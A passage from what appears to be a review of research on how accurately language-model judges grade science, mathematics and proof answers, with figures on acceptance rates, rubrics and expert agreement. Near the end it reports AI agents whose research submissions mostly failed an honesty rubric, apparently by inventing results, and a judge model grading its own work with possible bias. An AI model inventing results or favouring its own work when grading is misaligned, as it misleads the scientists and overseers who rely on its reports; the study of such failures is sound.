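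The knowledge column matters most for science, and it is where the reasoning models scored lowest. When o3-mini moved from low to high effort, its score rose by 20 points on the reasoning puzzles but by less than five on the knowledge pairs, and it still failed on about a third of those pairs. It gained just as little in mathematics, but from a starting score of 84%. A judge can often find a flaw in a logic puzzle by working through it again, but more working may not help if a response depends on a fact the judge doesn't know.

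Reward models, which give each response a numerical score, judged between 56% and 63% of the knowledge pairs correctly. One with only two billion parameters did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a reward model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't change its verdict, and random guessing would score 50%. A score of 63% is therefore less impressive from a reward model than from a judge that had to give the same verdict in both orders.

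The results also depend on which model wrote the answers. The researchers built a second set of 270 pairs from responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64% on GPT-4o's pairs to 45% on its own pairs, while GPT-4o's fell only from 57% to 54%. Part of Claude's drop arises because the researchers kept only questions that Claude answered unreliably. Anyone who uses a model to check its own uncertain answers faces much the same problem.

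Choosing the correct answer from a pair is also easier than judging one answer, because the judge knows that one of them is correct. JudgeBench therefore doesn't measure how often these models would accept a wrong answer presented alone.

### Newer models

Few studies have tested 2026 models as judges of science answers without a key. Nobody appears to have published true and false acceptance rates for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on GPQA or HLE. The two closest studies use slightly older or cheaper models, and neither tests a simple one-off verdict.

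In the larger study, *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a judge ranks eight candidate answers. The study mainly used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both to write the answers and to rank them. The judge received each candidate's reasoning but not a separate statement of the option chosen. The researchers measured how often it ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one, where 50% is chance. Their main analysis covers more than 15,000 questions, most from MMLU-Pro and the rest from GPQA, a medical test and a set of reasoning puzzles.

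The judge did well on questions that the answering model usually got right and badly on those it usually got wrong. Where correct answers were rarest, the judge ranked them below wrong ones more often than not. The pattern persisted when every set contained exactly two correct and six wrong answers, so it was not only due to harder questions having fewer correct candidates. Correct reasoning was also harder to tell apart from wrong reasoning on those questions.

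The judge needed a larger share of correct attempts on HLE than on the four main tests before its ranking became reliable. On the main tests, it reached half of its eventual improvement over chance when about 15% of the model's attempts at a question were correct. On HLE, reaching the same point required 29% for multiple-choice questions and 37% for open questions.

The below-chance result may understate how good the judge was. Ji and colleagues prompted the answering model to consider each option in turn, to get more varied answers. When only a few attempts out of dozens match the key, some will be lucky guesses with poor reasoning, and a good judge should rank them low. In other cases the key may be wrong. The researchers note that their labels don't show whether the reasoning is sound, but they don't separate these cases from the judge's real failures.

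The rankings were still useful for choosing a final answer. Taking the judge's first choice instead of the most common answer raised accuracy by 5.9 points on GPQA and 4.7 points on HLE's multiple-choice questions. The gain came from questions where the correct answer was in the minority. When more than five eighths but not all of the attempts were correct, the judge's first choice did 3.2 points worse than the most common answer across all the tests.

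Seeing the candidates' reasoning made little difference to the judge's accuracy in a smaller experiment on GPQA and HLE, which used 713 sets in which wrong answers outnumbered correct ones. The judge ranked correct candidates above wrong ones 68% of the time when it saw answers with reasoning and 65% of the time when it saw only answers. When the researchers mismatched the reasoning and answers within each set, the figure fell to 48%.

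*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) comes closer to the usual task because its judge accepts or rejects single answers. One model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims that can be checked separately. The judge may accept or reject the answer at once, or challenge the claim it finds weakest. The first model then defends that claim or changes its answer, and the exchange continues for up to 12 turns by the judge. An answer counts as accepted only if the judge approves it and the first model never changed it.

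The researchers report how many answers passed, how many of those were correct and how accurate the rest were. These figures are enough to estimate a and f.

| Answering model and judge | Test | Accepted | Precision | Correct among the rest | a | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 84.2% | about 54% | about 84% | about 54% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | about 54% | about 5% |
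| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE, 513 questions | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% | about 67% | about 39% |

The two GPQA results show that precision alone can be misleading. Haiku accepted more than half of the wrong answers, yet its precision was 84%, mainly because Sonnet got more than three quarters of the questions right. GPT-5.4-mini was far better at filtering out wrong answers. Only about two of the roughly 85 answers it accepted were wrong, though with so few errors, the true f could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. But GPT-5.4-mini also rejected nearly half of the correct answers.

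GPT-5.4-mini's result is the best evidence so far that a judge without a key can be trusted when it accepts a science answer. The result may not carry over to new questions, because GPQA has been public since 2023 and either model may have been trained on some of its questions. The test also depends on the first model not changing its answer, so the result is not due to the judge alone.

On HLE, an acceptance by Gemini 3.1 Pro multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7, the same as for o3 with the plain prompt a year earlier. Judges may still have improved in that time. About 46% of the GPT-5.5 answers that Gemini judged were correct, against 13% of the answers that o3 judged, and a stronger model's mistakes may be more convincing. The two studies also used different kinds of questions. Still, the results don't clearly show that judges improved faster than the models whose answers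 they checked.

Wrong keys account for some of Gemini's apparent errors, though probably not most. If 18% of the keys were wrong, about 50 of the 279 answers marked wrong would be correct, and Gemini would have accepted about 34 of those. Removing all 50 would lower its false acceptance rate from 39% to about 33%.

Weaker pairs of models did worse on HLE. For some, the answers the judge accepted were no more likely to be correct than those it rejected, or were even less likely. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to judges lacking the knowledge to challenge the claims they read. The researchers could detect the problem only because they had the answer key. A user without one would see no warning in an individual verdict, because the judge still gives reasons for accepting or rejecting each answer.

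## Must a judge be able to solve the question itself?

A judge can sometimes recognise a correct answer that it could not have produced, but its verdicts are much less reliable on questions it can't answer. Its verdicts can be unreliable even on questions it can answer. Checking is easiest relative to solving when a quick calculation can expose a wrong answer. When the answer depends on a specialist fact, the judge usually needs some prior knowledge of it.

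### Two views of checking

Some problems are far easier to check than to solve. Anyone can check a finished Sudoku in a minute or two, even if it took an hour to complete. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning in general by treating a solution as a path of deductions from the question to the answer. A solver has to find the path, while a judge only has to check that each step follows from the one before.

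This argument assumes that the candidate answer shows its steps and that the judge can tell a valid step from an invalid one. The wrong answer to the endiandric acid question, "[8π]-dis, [6π]-con and [4+2]", contains no steps to check unless the model adds its reasoning.

Errors also accumulate over long derivations. A model with a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right will get all of them right only 36% of the time. If it judges steps with the same 95% reliability, it will nearly always find fault with a wrong derivation, but also with 64% of correct ones. A judge that objects less readily will accept more correct derivations but also more wrong ones.

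The opposing view is that a judge must work out its own answer and compare it with the candidate's. Let s be the probability that the judge solves the question, and c the probability that it gives the same wrong answer as the candidate when both are wrong. If the judge's success doesn't depend on whether the candidate is right, it accepts correct answers at rate a = s and wrong ones at rate f = (1 − s)c. On a four-option question, c is one third if wrong choices are random. A judge that solved 40% of such questions would accept 40% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones.

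The open-weight judges that Bi and colleagues tested on GPQA accepted almost every answer. A poor solver that relied on its own answer would mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so these judges were probably accepting any answer in which they noticed nothing wrong. Persuasive reasoning makes that more likely.

### Judging questions that the judge got wrong

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compares judges' verdicts on questions they could and could not answer. The questions come from finance and mathematics, not science. Finance professionals wrote 160 of them, with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The other 40 are mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test, MT-Bench.

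Six models answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 responses received three human grades. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then acted as judges, either by accepting or rejecting a single response, or by choosing between a correct response and a wrong one. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders, measured by Cohen's κ.

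| Reference given to GPT-4o | Pairs, questions it answered correctly | Pairs, questions it got wrong | Single responses, questions it answered correctly | Single responses, questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| A human expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its κ on pairs fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. When it used an expert's answer, its κ fell only to 0.83. GPT-4o therefore graded poorly because it lacked the right answer, not because the responses to those questions were especially hard to grade.

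The fall to 0.16 comes from a harsh test, because the judge's own answer to those questions is in effect a wrong key. The condition with no reference is a fairer comparison, and there κ fell from 0.78 to 0.30. If GPT-4o had declared no ties, 0.30 would mean it chose the correct response in about 65% of pairs, so it kept some ability to judge answers it could not produce. Under the same conditions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.39 and Phi 4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, scored −0.08, which is no better than chance.

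The results for single responses are harder to interpret because κ depends on the base rate. Questions that GPT-4o answered correctly probably had more correct responses from other models. That may be why κ was only 0.59 on those questions even with an expert's reference, against 0.81 on the questions GPT-4o got wrong. The results for pairs don't have this problem because each pair contains exactly one correct response. They may still overstate the effect of not knowing the answer, since some of the wrong responses were GPT-4o's own, and judges tend to favour their own answers.

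Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges irrelevant or deliberately wrong references. They made the wrong ones by changing the conclusion of an expert's answer while keeping its style. The next table covers all five judges on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference | κ |
|---|---|
| A human expert's answer | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, approved by human graders | 0.61 |
| The answer to a different question | 0.50 |
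| None | 0.46 |
| An expert's answer, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A plausible but wrong reference answer did much more harm than an irrelevant one or none. A model's answer worked almost as well as an expert's once people had confirmed it was right, so an expert short of time could check model answers instead of writing new ones. Skipping the check is risky, because the researchers found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench.

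Judge errors only partly explain the low κ for wrong references, because a judge that follows a wrong reference has to reject correct responses. Judges did accept some responses that the wrong reference contradicted, usually because they misread the response or the reference, but in some cases because they recognized that the reference was wrong and overruled it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) also found that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with their own answer. This helps when the reference is wrong, but it removes the main advantage of having a reference when the judge is the one that is mistaken.

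### Does o3 judge better than it answers?

Nie and colleagues' results seem to favour the first view. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of their HLE questions correctly, but 65% of its verdicts on other models' answers were right. Accuracy at judging rose faster than accuracy at answering from o3-mini to o4-mini to o3, although the trend was less regular when the researchers added two more models. They took the gap between judging and answering as a reason to use models to screen answers to unsolved questions.

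The two percentages are not comparable, because a guess at the answer to an open question is almost never right, while a coin toss on whether an answer is correct is right half the time. In the researchers' comparison of judge designs, rejecting every answer would have been right 87% of the time.

Even a judge that could only solve the question itself and compare answers would probably beat 65% accuracy. Suppose it solves 20% of questions, and when it and the candidate are both wrong, they give the same answer one time in ten. If 130 of 1,000 candidate answers are correct, the judge accepts 26 of those and about 70 of the 870 wrong ones. About 826 of its verdicts are then correct, an accuracy of 83%.

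Balanced accuracy, the average of a and 1 − f, is a better measure here because tossing a coin and rejecting everything both score 50%. With the plain prompt, o3 scored about 67%, while the judge that solves and compares would score 56%. So reading the answers may well have helped o3 judge them.

But that 56% holds only if o3 was equally likely to solve every question. Other models' correct answers tend to come from the easier questions, and o3 could probably solve more than 20% of those. If it could solve a little over 40% of them, solving and comparing would have worked as well as its actual judging. Overall percentages are not enough to tell. A proper test would separate the questions that o3 could answer from those it could not, as Krumdick and colleagues did with their judges.

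Nie and colleagues also found that models that are better at answering questions are not always better judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3 but judged less accurately. With the strict three-stage pipeline, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged far more accurately than o3-mini despite being worse at answering. The second result is weak evidence of skill at judging, because Claude got its high accuracy by rejecting almost every answer.

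### Harder questions and stronger answering models

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied how judging changes with the difficulty of the question and the strength of the models. Fourteen open-weight models and GPT-4o answered questions from 12 benchmarks and judged answers to them. The benchmarks included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 MMLU-Pro questions and 901 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions come from GPQA Diamond and two logic tests, so the results on them are only partly about science.

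Each model attempted every question 64 times. The researchers measured a question's difficulty by the models' average success rate, then gave the judges a sample of answers, half right and half wrong where possible.

Judges accepted fewer correct answers as questions got harder, while the share of wrong answers they caught showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often work out their own answer for comparison, and that this answer is more often wrong on hard questions. In a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts on hard questions, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution for 39% of the correct answers it rejected. This supports the view that judges depend on solving the question themselves, but it leaves most of the wrongful rejections unexplained.

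Reasoning at length before giving a verdict didn't remove the effect of difficulty for two Qwen3 models. They accepted fewer correct answers and caught fewer wrong ones on hard questions than on easier ones.

The strength of the answering model mainly affected the false acceptance rate (f). Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama 3.1 8B, but 83% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern held for nearly all the judges and in all three subject groups.

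Weak models' answers often contain contradictions or arithmetic errors, or stop before reaching a result, and a judge can spot these flaws without having the solution. Strong models' answers have fewer of them, so a value of f measured on an older model's answers is likely to be too low for a newer model's.

Wrong answer keys may explain part of the rise in mathematics, because 600 of the problems came from GSM8K, where a review found many invalid questions.

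Over all the questions together, models that solved more also judged better. Within a narrow range of difficulty, the link was often weaker:

- **Hard mathematics problems.** Where 20% to 30% of all the models' attempts succeeded, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as judges.
- **Medium problems.** Where 40% to 50% of attempts succeeded, better solvers were consistently better judges, but the gain was small. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, against 70% for a model that solved about half.
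- **Easy problems.** Where at least 90% of attempts succeeded, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracies differed by about ten points.

These figures suggest that judges don't fully use their ability to solve problems. A model that solves 80% of a set of problems could answer each one without looking at the candidate answer, then accept the candidate only if it matched its own answer. It would accept 80% of correct candidates. Even if half of its wrong answers matched a wrong candidate, it would accept only 10% of wrong candidates. Its balanced accuracy would be 85%, ten points higher than Qwen3-32B achieved by judging directly.

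Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt that told judges to solve the problem first, and the effects of difficulty and of the answering model remained. But the judges could see the candidate answer while solving the problem, which may have influenced their solutions.

Having a judge solve the question and compare answers works badly when the judge can't solve it. On the hardest reasoning questions, some judges had a balanced accuracy below 50%, which is what random verdicts would score. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the small number of options. A judge that always picks a wrong option and accepts only answers that match it will reject every correct answer. With three options, it also accepts half of the wrong answers, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. With four options, as in GPQA, its balanced accuracy is 33%. If wrong choices are random, a judge using this method scores above 50% only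 when it solves questions more often than it would by guessing.

### Which science questions have cheap checks?

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues studied 37 open-weight models on nine sets of questions. They measured a judge's usefulness by its gain, which is the fraction of the answers it accepts that are correct, minus the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers. A gain of zero means an accepted answer is no more likely to be correct than any other.

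Gains were larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on GPQA and the science part of MMLU. Lu and colleagues argue that checking an answer to a specialist science question takes essentially the same knowledge as answering it. In the nitrogen question, for example, a judge that knows total entropy does not change in a reversible process can reject 2.89 J/K at once, but it can use the same law to find the correct answer, zero, just as quickly.

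Many questions in physics and chemistry have easy checks that can expose a wrong answer without a full solution. Nie and colleagues suggest building conservation laws and unit consistency into judges for these fields, although they left such rules out of their own judges, which had to cover many subjects. The table gives examples of four kinds of check.

| Check | A wrong answer that fails | A wrong answer that passes |
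|---|---|---|
| Units | A pendulum's period proportional to √(g/L), which has the units of frequency | The right formula, √(L/g), without the factor of 2π |
| Limiting cases | A formula for kinetic energy that does not become ½mv² at low speed | A formula that is right at low speed but wrong near the speed of light |
| Substitution | A function that does not satisfy the given equation | A function that satisfies the equation but not the starting conditions |
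| Conservation laws | A reaction equation with more oxygen atoms on one side than the other | A balanced equation for a reaction that does not happen |

Failing one of these checks shows that an answer is wrong, but passing usually doesn't show that it is right. Substitution can show that an answer is right if the question has only one solution and the answer satisfies every condition.

Since a correct answer should pass all these checks, a judge that applies them properly can lower f without lowering a. For example, o3 with the plain prompt had a precision of 21% on HLE. If these checks had removed a third of the wrong answers it accepted, its precision would have risen to about 28%.

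Some answers are hard to find but easier to check. To identify a compound from its spectrum, a chemist may have to consider many possible structures, while a judge only has to predict the spectrum of the proposed structure and compare it with the data. A mismatch is good evidence against the proposal, but a match is weaker evidence for it because another structure might fit equally well.

Quick checks also help only if the judge uses them. Lu and colleagues incorrectly say that no shortcut exists for checking the product of two matrices. The judge can multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results. This takes far less work than repeating the full multiplication, and it very rarely misses an error if the judge repeats it a few times. A model that redoes the full multiplication gets no benefit from this shortcut.

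The answering model may have already run the same checks. Lu and colleagues searched answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, against 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Wrong answers from current reasoning models are therefore less likely to contain errors that a simple check of units or arithmetic would catch.

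### Recognising a fact without recalling it

Answers to questions about specialist facts are usually hard to check without knowing the subject. In the HLE question about a complete oculomotor palsy, "midbrain" and "reticular formation" are both real structures in the right part of the body, so neither is obviously wrong, and a judge has to know where the nerve's nucleus lies. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) notes that a judge without a reference may lack knowledge of recent events, rare subjects and specialised fields. More reasoning is unlikely to make up for missing knowledge, as o3-mini's results on JudgeBench suggested.

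A model can sometimes recognise a fact that it can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight small open-weight models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could tell whether a statement of a fact was true before they could give the fact when asked. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to recall much faster than the ability to recognise.

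Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in much larger models by asking about real events. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. A judge that could only solve and compare would get at most 75%, because it would reject half the correct scores. This is better evidence than o3's HLE results that a model can judge answers it could not have given.

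GPT-5.4 might do less well on science answers, because a strong model's wrong answers to science questions are likely to be tempting, and tempting wrong answers are harder to reject. In a test on weekly music charts, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models had to reject songs that had not held a given position in a given week. They rejected a song less often when it had held that position in a neighbouring week than when the researchers had picked it at random from the other top-ten songs.

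The models also needed enough training data about a fact to judge it well. They did well on stock prices but poorly on winning lottery numbers, which few people write about. Obscure scientific facts may be closer to the lottery numbers. More reasoning did not improve judging overall, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, refused to answer most questions about the less well-covered facts but still gave verdicts on them. So a model may abstain less often when it judges answers than when it gives them.

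Models can also misjudge answers when facts change. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their small models with a new answer to an invented question, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A judge of science answers could similarly know the current value of a measured quantity and still accept a value that later experiments have replaced.

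## How well do judges grade derivations, proofs and open-ended scientific answers?

With a detailed marking scheme, the best judges give a set of long answers nearly the same total mark as experts do, but they are less reliable on individual answers. Of seven judges tested on university-level proofs, the most accurate passed 38% of the proofs that experts had failed. A newer judge of AI-written research papers agreed with scientists about whether each paper had met its goal, but matched fewer than half of their comments on scientific quality.

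### From a key to a rubric

A final-answer key works for the endiandric acid question because the answer is a short list of reaction types. It would not work if the question asked for the full mechanism, since two answers can reach the same product by different steps. A proof has no final answer to match, because the question already states the conclusion. A research plan can take several good forms, and nobody knows in advance which will succeed.

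A rubric splits an expert's judgement into items, each worth some points. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) published 60 research questions in physics, chemistry and biology, each with a 10-point rubric. One question is how changing the bridging nitrogen atoms in nickel phthalocyanine, a ring-shaped dye molecule, affects its properties. An answer earns a full point for explaining that the traditional synthesis forms all the bridges in one step, which leaves chemists little control over them. It earns half a point for mentioning the method's limits without this explanation. A judge with the rubric doesn't need to know how chemists make phthalocyanines, but it still has to decide whether a vague sentence gives this explanation.

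When a rubric adds up points for required statements, an answer may lose none for a false statement that the rubric's author did not foresee. FrontierScience counts seven points out of ten as success, so an answer can also pass with a fatal error in a step worth three points or less.

### Olympiad answers: close totals, larger errors on single items

*ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared language model judges with human markers on the theory papers of the 2025 International Physics and Chemistry Olympiads. Five 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the papers, and two gold medallists in each subject marked the answers together. The judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had the official answers, full solutions and marking schemes. For every model on both exams, the judges' totals came within one point of the medallists', out of 30 in physics and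 60 in chemistry. The olympiads are for school students, so these results may not hold for graduate-level questions. The benchmark also includes the biology olympiad, but a program marks it from a fixed key.

The errors on individual items were larger than the totals suggest.

| Judge and exam | Items marked | Average error, as a share of the item's marks | Correlation with medallists |
|---|---|---|---|
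| Gemini 3.1 Pro, physics | 200 | 9.2% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, physics | 200 | 9.7% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, chemistry | 324 | 7.5% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, chemistry | 324 | 13.8% | 0.87 |

In physics, Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by an average of 0.066 points per item, or 2.6 points over the about 40 items per model. For the totals to differ by no more than one point, the judge must typically have given a total of at least 0.8 points too many on some items and at least 0.8 too few on others. In chemistry, if the marks were spread evenly over the items, Gemini 3.5 Flash's errors would come to about 8 points out of 60, nearly all of which cancelled out.

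Zhao and colleagues argue from the correlations that the close totals aren't due only to errors cancelling out. They are right, since a judge that marked at random would show no correlation. But the errors still matter to a developer who rewards individual derivations in training. Even a one-point error can matter for a total, since the medallists gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.71 points in chemistry, just above the gold medal threshold of 36.6.

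The totals probably also overstate the judges' accuracy, because the researchers tuned the grading system on these same answers. They supplied the medallists' reasons for their marks, required a separate score for each part and added rules for known problem cases. A new exam marked by experts would be a fairer test.

Judges had the most trouble when the answer was a molecular structure. In a test on 50 such answers, the four judges each gave at least half a point too much on some of them (5, 8, 9 and 21 answers respectively). The medallists gave no marks for a description that could fit several molecules, whereas a lenient judge may fill in what the answer leaves out. In one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro described partly reasonable reactions but kept using a two-ring, decalin-like skeleton where the answer needed three rings. The medallists gave it no marks for the three compounds that followed.

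The choice of judge also affected the score. Six judges marked the same Gemini 3.5 Flash answers to the 2026 exams. Their average totals ranged from 27.75 to 29.75 out of 30 in physics, and from 54.4 to 57.1 out of 60 in chemistry. Differences that large make it hard to compare closely matched models when different judges score them.

### University-level proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is a large study of proof grading in mathematics, not science. It uses 272 problems from ten areas at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them. Where possible, two experts marked each problem independently, and a third settled disagreements. Seven language-model judges then marked the same proofs.

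The experts placed each proof on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of adding up points. A proof with a small step left unexplained gets 0.9, and one with a single isolated error gets 0.75. Proofs pass at 0.9 or above, and the experts passed 67.7% of them. The next table shows three of the judges. Some of the true acceptance rates and all the precision and κ figures are calculated from the published pass rates and error rates.

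| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed (f) | Sound proofs passed (a) | Precision | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 91% | 83% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 88% | 82% | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 98% | 73% | 0.28 |

Llama 4 Maverick was of little use as a filter, because passing every proof unread would have given a precision of 68%. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancelled out. Out of every 1,000 proofs, it passed about 128 flawed ones and failed about 83 sound ones.

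Leniency varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average mark was 0.36 too high and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 too high. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4.5 were more accurate even in the subjects where they were most lenient, with average marks 0.20 and 0.18 too high. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 marked about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the judges marked answers down for leaving out routine steps, which the experts accepted.

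These judges graded each problem with its own rubric, which experts had revised. For a question about finding a path through a network, the rubric lays out nearly the whole argument, including an inequality the judge should check. A judge with a short answer key rarely accepts a wrong answer, but grading a proof is harder, even with a rubric. The proof may word each step differently or take another valid route, and the judge still has to work out whether each step holds.

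The study may make the judges look worse than they are in practice, for two reasons. First, some of the flawed proofs were close to passing. GPT-5.2 Pro's average error was 0.13, slightly less than the gap between 0.75 and 0.9, so many of the proofs it wrongly passed may have had only one isolated mistake. The judges were just as lenient when the researchers asked for a simple pass or fail, so the marking scale was not the cause. Second, the judges had to give a score before explaining it, so models that don't reason before replying, such as Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, had no chance to work through the proof first. The 38% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which does reason before replying, is therefore a better guide to newer judges.

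The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised the use of advanced theorems without derivation. Its correlation with the experts' marks barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, and they concluded that more detailed instructions have diminishing returns. But the experts had marked with the original rubric, so a judge that fully followed the stricter one should have agreed with them less. The result shows that GPT-5.2 Pro largely did not apply the extra rules, not that it couldn't benefit from a better rubric.

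One way to make grading easier is to choose problems that require a proof but also have a final answer. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) uses 382 such problems from school-level competitions. A model first checks whether the final answer is correct, which removes many bad solutions, and then checks that each step is justified. This filter was right on 93.5% of 200 solutions, measured against GPT-5.4's verdicts, with manual checks where the two disagreed. If both models missed a flaw, the filter's verdict would still have counted as correct.

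*Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) argues against QEDBench's premise that mathematical proofs written in words need a judge, because a computer can check a formal version line by line. A judge would then only have to decide whether the formal statement matches the original question. This is a good answer for much of mathematics, but a reaction mechanism or an experimental plan has no equivalent formal version. A physics derivation may have one, but a proof checker can't check whether the derivation's approximations suit the physical system.

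### Research-level science

FrontierScience uses GPT-5 as its judge, which reads an answer and the rubric and returns a single number of points. GPT-5.2, the best model when the test came out, passed 25% of the research questions and 77% of a separate set of olympiad-style questions with short answers.

There is little evidence that GPT-5's marks are right. The guidelines for question writers require that model and human judgements with the rubric don't meaningfully differ, but this is a design rule, not a measured rate of agreement. Wang and colleagues list the reliability of rubrics as a limitation. A judge that is half a point too generous would pass every answer that deserved 6.5. Some marks may also be too low, because the writers discarded or changed questions on which OpenAI's own models scored highly. As with HLE's wrong keys, a question whose rubric unfairly withheld marks was more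 likely to survive this filter, although at least two other experts reviewed each question.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had scientists audit a current judge. Ten scientists, most with links to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own computational research, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also set out what each follow-up had to show to succeed. Nine AI agents attempted all 15, submitting a paper, code and logs for each. GPT-6 Astra judged the submissions item by item, using one rubric for the scientific goals and another for honesty. A submission had to satisfy every item to pass, so a strong result could not make up for an invented one. None of the 135 submissions passed, and 114 failed the honesty rubric.

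For the audit, each scientist read three of the AI-written papers on their topic without knowing which agent had written them. The researchers split the scientists' comments into separate points and checked whether the rubric covered each point and whether the judge's assessment agreed with it.

| Question to the scientist | Points raised | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, of points covered | Judge agreed, of all points |
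|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Is it close to your own paper in quality or impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The perfect score on the first question is less impressive than it looks because no submission passed. Most of the 41 verdicts were therefore probably negative, and a judge that rejected every paper might have done as well. For the other two questions, the comparison starts from scientists' criticisms, so a judge that failed every item would agree with every criticism the rubric covered. The audit therefore shows how often the judge missed faults that scientists saw, but provides little evidence of how often it found faults that weren't there. The last two questions also cover more than the rubrics were meant to measure.

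GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the nine agents. It passed 11 of its own 15 submissions for honesty, and six from the next best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol. The scientists did not audit any of GPT-6 Astra's papers, so the study can't show whether its work was more honest or its judging was biased. Its judging was fairly consistent, though. It judged 52 submissions four times each and gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade every time, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

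A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 32 programs that simulate heat, waves or fluids, with planted errors such as a reversed sign. Gemini 2.5 Flash often noticed that a program gave impossible results but blamed the wrong part of the code. In 31% of the cases where it correctly rejected a program, its explanation missed every planted error. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash always found at least one. Another model graded the explanations, so these figures are approximate. An accuracy score based on verdicts would not reveal these faulty explanations, which could mislead a scientist who used them to fix the program.

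### How well do experts agree with each other?

A judge's error rate means little without knowing how often experts disagree, because no judge can agree with two experts who give the same derivation different marks. Neither ScienceArena nor Lee and colleagues' audit measures this disagreement. The two medallists in each ScienceArena subject marked jointly, and only one scientist commented on each paper in the audit.

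Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, compare a model judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. They asked models to find formulas that fit real scientific data, then had GPT-5.4-mini check each formula against conditions taken from published papers. For example, one formula fitted a set of nuclear physics data well but failed because it predicted a resonance peak that doesn't exist. On a sample of 135 items, the judge's agreement with the majority of five experts was κ = 0.82, which was within the range for pairs of experts. It was well above the 0.56 for GPT-5.2 Pro on proofs, probably because each item was narrow and the judge could test it by running code.

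A judge whose agreement with experts is "within the human range" can still be less accurate than a typical expert. Suppose each expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no items and their errors are independent. Two experts then agree on 82% of items, and a perfect judge agrees with a single expert on only 90%. The majority of five experts is right about 99% of the time, which makes it a much better standard. But a judge that was right on only 83% of items would agree with that majority about 82% of the time, as often as two experts agree with each other. A fairer comparison would set the judge's agreement with the majority against how often each expert agrees with the majority of the others.

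### Why rubrics are scarce too

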